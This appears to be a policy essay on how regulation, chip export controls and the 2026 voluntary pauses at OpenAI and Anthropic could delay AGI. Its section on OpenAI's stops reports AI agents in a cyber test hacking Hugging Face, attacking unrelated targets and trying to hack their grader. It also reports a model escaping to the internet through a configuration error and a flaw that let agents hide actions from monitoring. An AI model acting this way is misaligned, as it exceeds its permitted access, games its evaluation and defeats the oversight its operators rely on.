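A pause should discourage researchers less if its end date is known, because a laboratory can keep its staff together for 60 days but perhaps not for an unknown period. Researchers may not trust the date, though, after seeing a pause planned for 60 days last four times as long.

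### Open models and other AI research

The stem-cell and implant studies show that chilling effects can cut a field's output in one country by a third or more for years. Similar claims about AI laws have often been predictions, and neither Krishnan nor Belrose measured the effects they expected the laws to have on researchers.

The 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, centred on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Opponents argued that developers would stop releasing these models for fear of being held liable for what other people did with them. The governor vetoed the bill, so no one could observe how developers would behave under it. The debate could still have discouraged some releases, just as uncertainty may have discouraged stem-cell research before Bush announced his policy.

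DuPont's withdrawal makes the opponents' argument more plausible. A company that gives a model away may earn little or nothing from each user, so even a small expected liability could outweigh the benefit of releasing it. Researchers who depended on the model would lose access, even though no rule restricted their own work. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because small innovators often depend on large suppliers of general-purpose products.

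Unlike DuPont, sellers of AI chips would have a strong reason to accept some liability or raise their prices instead of leaving, because AI is a major market for them.

Measuring how much rules discourage research would be harder in AI than it was for stem cells. Frontier companies keep many discoveries secret, so a fall in publications could mean that they are doing less research or publishing less of it. Furman and colleagues warn that their method would be less suitable if scientists had changed which papers they cited to avoid funders' attention. Greater secrecy could still delay AGI somewhat by making companies rediscover what their competitors already know.

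### Companies with large legal departments

One objection is that frontier AI research takes place in a few companies that can afford excellent lawyers to work out what a law means and defend them if someone sues.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits over one type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the company being sued was around 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. But its patenting didn't slow down, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Other types of device were unaffected. If AI companies responded the same way, lawsuits would delay products much more than research, and might delay AGI only by reducing the companies' revenue.

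Large companies can be discouraged too. In the implant study, patents fell significantly even among the six largest patent holders, though by less than among other companies. Wealthy companies are also more attractive targets for lawsuits. Patients sued DuPont partly because it could pay when Vitek couldn't. When a few companies do most of the research, one company's caution can affect much of the field unless a competitor takes the risk.

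How much a rule delays AGI by discouraging research depends heavily on whether the effect reaches the frontier AI companies. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that algorithms account for ln(3) / ln(15) = 41 percent of the combined growth. Suppose also that researchers outside those companies contribute a fifth of algorithmic progress, and that a rule cuts their output by 40 percent.

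| Whose research falls by 40 percent | Slowdown in algorithmic progress | AGI due in 60 months arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers only | 8 percent | 2 months late |
| Everyone | 40 percent | 12 months late |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that algorithmic progress falls in proportion to research output and that the full chill starts immediately. The implant decline took years to build up, so a similar chill might have little effect if AGI were only a year away.

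### Who gains from vagueness

A regulator that only wants to delay AGI could use a vague rule to stop research without any enforcement, because people may abandon legal projects when they are unsure what the rule forbids. But the people most likely to do so are those who can't afford legal advice, and their work may have little effect on when AGI arrives. To slow the frontier companies, the rule would have to be so unclear that even their lawyers couldn't interpret it, and the penalties would have to be large enough to worry a very rich company.

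Vagueness is much worse for a good regulator. Under a risk ceiling, it could even lengthen the delay, because it can also discourage safety research. For example, researchers testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon have to try to get that help from it. A loosely worded ban on seeking such information could cover their tests. Flu researchers faced a similar problem, since experiments that make a virus more contagious can also reveal which mutations to watch for. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* calls for a more precise definition of the experiments that raise safety concerns.

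Liability can also encourage safety research, so a good regulator doesn't have to avoid it altogether. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports research that found 14 percent fewer medical device patents in American states that had limited malpractice damages. One explanation is that doctors who face less liability have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. Galasso and Luo (2024) also found that companies introduced safer devices during and after litigation than before it. A regulator could therefore make the company that sells the final product clearly liable, while a written exemption for outside testers and a quick way to get a ruling would limit how much liability discourages research.

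## Chip export controls as a test of deliberate delay

Few of the regulators discussed so far set out to slow a technology. The United States has been trying to slow Chinese AI since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced chips to China. These controls are the closest real case of a government deliberately slowing another country's AI, and they have lasted long enough for researchers to measure how far behind Chinese models are.

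### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules, which officials justify on national security grounds. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the original aim as restricting China's access to processors that could support advanced AI and military uses. In announcing its newest rule in November, BIS (2026) wrote that the United States wants other countries to adopt US technology for legitimate business, while keeping sensitive technology from threatening US security.

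Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, infers from the rules a broader aim of preserving America's lead in AI over China. On this reading, the controls are meant to deny China the best chips and cripple its ability to make its own.

This goal differs from those of both delay-only and good regulation. Success is measured by the gap between the United States and China, so faster American progress would serve the goal as well as slowing China would, and AGI need not arrive later.

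Since late 2025, the government has also pursued a commercial aim that conflicts with the first. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended limited sales in January 2026 by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

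### The main steps since 2022

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales of Nvidia's H100 and similar chips to China, and made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories |
| October 2023 | Banned the H800, which the first rules had allowed, and exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China |
| December 2024 | Restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
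| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips worldwide, but never enforced it |
| January 2026 | Began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia also asked to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, but the US government never agreed. The January policy capped shipments to China at half of those to American customers, and chips that passed through the United States on the way faced a 25 percent tariff.

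Washington approved sales of Nvidia chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing held back most of the chips because it wants to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why.

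For part of 2026, China's own government was restricting its developers' access to compute. It apparently accepts some delay to its AI to build a domestic chip industry. Its restrictions make it harder to tell how much of any Chinese compute shortage results from the American rules.

### How fewer and worse chips should slow a developer

A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, which leaves it less revenue to buy more chips. Suppose an H200 performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak and achieves 30 percent of that in practice. A company with 10,000 of them would need more than eight months to complete a training run of the size Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could in principle finish the same run in about four days.

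Older chips also provide less computing for the same money. President Trump suggested in November that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year and sellers don't cut the price of old chips, a two-year-old chip provides 45 percent as much computing per dollar as a new one, and a three-year-old chip provides 30 percent. With training compute growing fivefold a year, always selling China chips that old would set Chinese developers back by six to nine months of compute growth. This modest delay would stay about the same every year.

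In early 2025, BIS officials expected the controls to matter more over time. Blackwell chips were about to become standard outside China, and Chinese developers would have to keep using older ones.

Chinese companies say the controls hurt them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has admitted that limited access to chips is a significant obstacle. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. These statements are good evidence that the companies want more chips, but neither includes an estimate of the lost time.

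National compute totals are a poor guide to what each side can use, because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. The training compute of individual models is more informative, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of it alongside its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Developer's country | Release | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
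| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Chinese developers were training with much less compute than their American rivals, which was the aim of the controls. DeepSeek-R1 used about a fifth as much as GPT-4 had two years earlier. However, Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. A shortage of money, as well as of chips, may also have limited the Chinese runs.

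### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. The gap stayed between four and fourteen months.

More recent measurements mostly cover open models, but the strongest of these now come largely from China. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put the average at three months.

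In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its own cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

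Small differences between these figures mean little, because the estimated lag depends heavily on the method. On Epoch AI's index, the lag is four months, which is the time since a closed model first matched today's best open one. The current gap is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year. At that rate, open developers would need about seven months to reach today's frontier.

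Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On an independent index, K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI and CAISI then tested K3 on exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

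### Why the lag isn't the effect of the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them. If Chinese developers would have been three months behind anyway, a seven-month lag means the controls delayed them by four months. The delay would be zero if they would have been seven months behind without the controls, and the full seven months if they would have been level with the Americans. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls took effect, so it provides no earlier baseline.

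The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison because it could buy American chips freely. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, a level American models had reached about eight months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 had already scored well above that. A seven-month lag can therefore occur without export controls. But Mistral is much smaller than Alibaba or Tencent, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would have done with more chips.

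The controls may have worked even if Chinese developers' lag has held steady. A one-off cut in compute would leave a steady lag, and only slower growth in compute would widen it. The measurements fit a one-off loss better than a growing one, unless something else has been helping them catch up at the same time.

Estimates of training compute suggest that some Chinese models lag by less than their compute disadvantage would predict. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a developer with *k* times less compute but equally good algorithms should be ln(*k*) / ln(15) years behind. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which implies a lag of 12 months, and Grok 4 used about 119 times as much, which implies 21 months. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed by about seven months, since OpenAI's o3 had passed its score in April 2025. For Qwen3-Max, the same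 comparison with GPT-5 implies a lag of between six and seven months, so the gap between predicted and actual lag is mainly found in models trained with the least compute.

### Rented and smuggled chips

The lag may be small because Chinese developers have had more compute than the controls were supposed to allow. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States banned sales to China. Data centres in those four countries rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

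Providing computing power to Chinese companies as a service appeared to be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that such services fell outside its export rules. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already banned exporting chips to provide them to Chinese companies.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times the yearly rate of Nvidia's recent licensed sales to China. Some of the lost sales would have been to customers outside China, because the rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries.

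Other chips reached Chinese developers illegally. American officials have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models on banned Blackwell chips. A recent study found numerical patterns in several Chinese open models that also suggest training on Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show how many chips the companies had, or whether they smuggled the chips in or rented them abroad.

The new rule should eventually provide better evidence. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.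 If rented chips were a main reason the lag stayed small, the lag should start to grow in 2027.

The threshold still allows some training. On the earlier assumptions, 750 H200s could train a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking in about seven months, but would need more than nine years for one the size of GPT-5. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A company might therefore rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for one large training run but fine for many small experiments. Since researchers could have tested about half the innovations in Peter Barnett's catalogue on eight chips, the rule will probably restrict training much more than research.

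### Stockpiles, domestic chips and efficient methods

Chinese companies also bought chips and parts before each ban took effect. News outlets reported the memory restrictions six months before they began, which gave Huawei time to stockpile memory for its Ascend AI chips. But stockpiles lose their value fairly quickly. If a leading developer's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, chips that matched its whole supply in 2023 would be less than a tenth of its supply in 2026. Stockpiles can help explain why Chinese developers kept up in 2024, but not why they were still close behind in 2026.

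Domestic chips should matter more as time passes. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can't buy the newest chip-printing machines, but it can make fairly advanced chips with older machines and extra steps. Rhodium Group cites a report that SMIC raised the share of usable Ascend chips from 20 to 40 percent in about a year, which doubles output from the same number of wafers. Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still servicing machines in Chinese factories because their governments had refused to copy the American restrictions on servicing. In early 2025, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory still looked like a serious limit on Chinese output.

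Efficient methods clearly helped too. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, used several new techniques that made training and running models cheaper, and DeepSeek charged about 4 percent as much for R1 as OpenAI did for the comparable o1. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from July 2025, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, while an open model that OpenAI released a month later scored 140 with almost the same training compute. This comparison doesn't prove that Chinese methods were better, because OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

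The chip shortage may have pushed Chinese companies towards these methods, as Belrose predicted would happen under a pause. DeepSeek published much of what it found, and Rhodium Group expected American developers to use its techniques to build larger models. If they did, the export controls meant to slow China also gave some help to the United States, which was ahead.

### Learning from American models

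Chinese developers can also save time by copying. They can train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation, and they can use or steal algorithms that American researchers have discovered. Copying doesn't require smuggled chips, and it would explain why the lag stayed steady, because developers who learn from the leader advance at the same pace as the leader.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploiting software. A plausible reason is that American companies train their public models to refuse such requests, so a model trained on their outputs would have few useful answers to learn from. But Moonshot might instead have focused on popular benchmarks, which would produce the same pattern.

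The more Chinese companies depend on copying American ones, the more a slowdown in the United States would slow China. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would slow China considerably, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

A simple model shows what follows from their estimates of a four-to-eight-month American lead and about a year for China to catch up after a halt. Let the leader's full speed be 1 and its lead be *g* months of full-speed progress. Suppose that each month of lead gives the follower more to copy:

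follower's speed = c + r · g

Here *c* is the follower's speed when it has nobody to copy, and *r* measures how much each month of lead helps. If the lead has settled at G months, both countries move at the same speed, so c + r · G = 1. If the leader then halts, the follower catches up after

G · ln(1 / c) / (1 − c) months.

Setting this to 12 months gives *c*. The last column of the table shows where the lead would settle if the United States slowed to half speed.

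| American lead now | China's speed with nobody to copy | Lead after the US slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 percent | 1.9 months |
| 6 months | 20 percent | 2.2 months |
| 8 months | 42 percent | 1.1 months |

The middle row is close to Gan's estimate that copying accounts for about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In all three rows, China eventually slows to half speed as well and stays slightly behind. The United States could therefore double the time to AGI and stay ahead, even without any agreement from China.

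This depends heavily on the estimate that China would need 12 months to catch up, which is an untested judgement. If China needed only eight months to catch up from six months behind, its independent speed would be about 55 percent of America's, and it would overtake America if America slowed to half speed.

The speed at which Chinese developers could progress independently can also change. A company may copy because it takes fewer resources, even if it could do the research itself. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would move people and chips from distillation to original work, and DeepSeek's efficiency methods suggest that some would do it well. During a long slowdown, domestic chip production would raise their independent speed further. A slowdown of a few months would therefore probably spread to China more completely than one of several years.

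Lifland and colleagues also argue that slower progress could protect the lead by giving American companies time to improve their security, which they consider far too weak to stop a determined government. If the United States raced to superhuman AI with its current security, China might steal the result almost immediately. A slowdown would not bring this benefit if the companies failed to improve their security.

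### Slowing the followers without slowing the leader

Slowing only the followers doesn't delay AGI. If American developers would reach it in 60 months and Chinese developers in 72, controls that slow the Chinese developers by a year would make them reach it in month 84, but AGI would still arrive in month 60.

The November rule could make artificial general intelligence arrive slightly earlier. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule wouldn't reduce the company's revenue because it has a backlog of orders for its newest chips. Other customers, many of them American, will buy the chips that Chinese companies would have rented. If this gave the leading developer 10 percent more compute, it would reach artificial general intelligence about three weeks sooner.

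The controls are more useful to a regulator who also slows the leader. In the same example, they raise the longest delay that American rules alone could cause from 12 months to 24. A longer American lead also weakens the claim that domestic rules would let China win the race, so Congress might pass such rules more easily. A delay-only regulator would want both export controls and domestic rules, and so might a good regulator who needed more time for safety research.

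But the controls could make China less willing to join an international agreement that would allow a much longer delay. China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures after the November rule. Trump and Xi still met three days later and agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability". Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips.

A government that wanted to delay AGI by controlling chips would also face the enforcement problems of the past four years. BIS took until late 2026 to restrict rented computing, and it still needs other governments to stop their companies from supplying what it restricts. The US government also reversed its policy on H200 exports after Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the chip. Enforcing a limit on the leading American developers would avoid much of the trouble abroad, since their offices and many of their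 data centres are under American law, but these developers could lobby at least as hard as Nvidia did.

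## What the pauses and held releases of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training or held back finished models because of safety concerns. No law required this, but the cases give some idea of how much time a frontier developer loses when it stops and what it takes to start again.

### OpenAI's stops

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack their grader.

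OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could restart. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

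OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The decision was OpenAI's own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks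 after reaching its conclusion. The planned release date wasn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

OpenAI justified going ahead partly with a test based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while OpenAI recorded no such attempts by Astra. OpenAI designed this test itself and decided when its safeguards were good enough.

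The new safeguards still had gaps. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the stop began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the stop, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

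OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had described further weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

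On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

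In the autumn, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects. It is also setting up computing systems that make its models harder to steal.

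According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic has delayed training a new model and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and suspended the general release of new ones. From now on, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

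Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day wait also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. However, Anthropic had already told investors about the pretraining delay in its stock market listing documents, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did postpone something.

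### Lost development time and lost release time

| Stop | Length | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Release |
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Development |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Development |
| OpenAI delays Astra | Under four weeks after the announcement | Both |
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Development |
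| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, no end date announced | Release |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | Development |
| Anthropic suspends general release of new frontier models | No end date announced | Release |

Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, the longest completed stop, but this is probably weak evidence about delays to AGI, because a company can still use a model internally while holding back its release. Delaying internal deployment, as Anthropic did with another model, is more likely to slow research, because researchers can't use the model in the meantime.

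OpenAI's halts of two weeks and 11 days total 25 days. They would have delayed the company by that long if all of its progress had depended on the halted work and it never made up any of the time. The August halt probably caused a delay shorter than its full length, because other research continued. Each day of the September halt may have delayed OpenAI more than a day of the August one, because researchers also lost the use of their best models. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how long the delays were.

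Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used his group's model to estimate that if Anthropic started pretraining six weeks late, dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of only two to three days. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues, and a later run can use the better methods found in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

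The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic applied it to every new AI model. In Lifland's model, this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The delays accumulate because each AI model has to wait before it can help build the next.

Some of the cost of a stop continues after training resumes. OpenAI now uses classifiers and automated investigators to monitor its models during training and testing. It estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, the same chips would do only 1 / 1.2 = 83 percent as much other work. By the formula for a one-off cut, with compute growing fivefold a year, that would set the company back by

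ln(1.2) / ln(5) = 0.11 years,

or about six weeks. The true figure should be well below that, because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing. Even so, the safeguards might end up costing as much time as the halts during which OpenAI installed them.

The financial costs are harder to judge. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, far less than the price of a frontier training run. Both companies say slowing down also hurts them competitively, and Amodei calls Anthropic's delays "costly". Investors may not have agreed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

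### Why the capability index can't settle the question

The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index stayed close to its earlier trend up to September 2026, but the index is too coarse to show that the pauses and held releases made no difference.

The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Losing 25 days of progress would lower the score by

14 × 25 / 365 = 0.96 points,

and companies release new leading models irregularly, so the score often jumps by more than that. A gap of one point could just mean that a model came out a few weeks earlier or later than usual. The September stop also came too late to affect the score that month, and any effect of the August holds on later versions of Astra would appear only once those versions came out.

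Holding back a release could affect the index more than halting training. If a company keeps the world's best model private for four months, the public frontier could fall almost five points behind its trend even though development never slowed. The score would jump when the model came out.

Even a long series wouldn't show what would have happened without the stops. If other companies are speeding up as much as METR thinks Anthropic is, the frontier might have risen above its old trend without the stops, so they could have caused a delay even if the frontier stayed on trend.

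OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI and said Astra could turn out to mark its arrival, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, the 2026 stops delayed AGI by a few weeks at most, because Astra came out on 3 September. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher or TED-AI in 2027 use a higher standard.

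### Voluntary stops and legal ones

A company that stops voluntarily can choose a convenient moment. Anthropic postponed a training run it hadn't begun, so it didn't have to abandon half-finished work. A law could take effect mid-run, or stop all research on more capable models, including the work that kept Anthropic's estimated delay down to a few days.

The company also decides when to resume. OpenAI restarted its training within weeks, once it was satisfied with its own safeguards. An outside regulator might take much longer to reach the same conclusion, especially if it was still deciding what to require. But a law with a fixed end date might let a company resume before it would have chosen to.

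Competitors kept working during these stops, which limits how much the stops could have delayed AGI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day halt. A law that bound every American frontier developer would remove this limit within the country, along with one reason to keep a stop short. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control.

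But companies that choose to stop don't look for ways around their own decision. Under a compulsory pause, some would probably reclassify research or move it abroad. A law could therefore cause longer or shorter delays than those of 2026. The 2026 delays are better evidence of how a pause works in practice. OpenAI could halt particular kinds of training quickly, keep safety work going and restart the rest in stages, so a pause doesn't have to shut down a whole company.

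### The dispute over pacing the frontier

Amodei's September essay called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have far more to study. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend.

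He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* asks for government support for an international effort that, as Lifland and colleagues quote it, would develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The letter does not ask anyone to slow AI down now.

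OpenAI had already been "begging for someone to slow the AI race", according to the headline of Curi, Mills and Fried (2026). Altman then backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. He added that pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators.

One objection was that the companies hadn't named a model they would delay. In September, the only step Anthropic took on its own was to promise evaluators access, which lets them check whether a company is slowing down but doesn't slow it down. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Zvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

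Anthropic's postponed training run partly answers the objection, though a delay of a few days to dangerous capabilities is much shorter than a year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, goes further and proposes a law requiring frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

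Lifland estimates that this rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the delay would be less than half the shorter period Amodei said would help. The proposed law would also let the government block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. That power could add anywhere from no delay to years, depending on how the government used it.

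Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland disagrees about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so other countries would have to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

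Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by the United States alone, and much less to one that China joined and other countries could verify. Zvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, the disagreement is really about the benefits of AI and whether companies can already build it safely.

### Governments and bills

The American government didn't order any of these companies to stop training. It learned of the Astra delay from OpenAI, and the accord it arranged in September is voluntary. It has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline doesn't oblige either government to slow AI down.

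Pressure for restrictions is growing in Congress. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar says the law should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

A ban only on systems well beyond the level of skilled people might not delay AGI, because a company could legally build AGI and stop there. It might still slow companies down, though. They can't predict exactly how capable a new model will be, so they might stay well below the limit to avoid crossing it by accident. Investors might also spend less on AGI if the law forbade anything better. A broader definition of the banned systems could have a much larger effect, since AI already outperforms people in many fields.

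The limits OpenAI proposed on 30 November would probably change the date of AGI even less. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".
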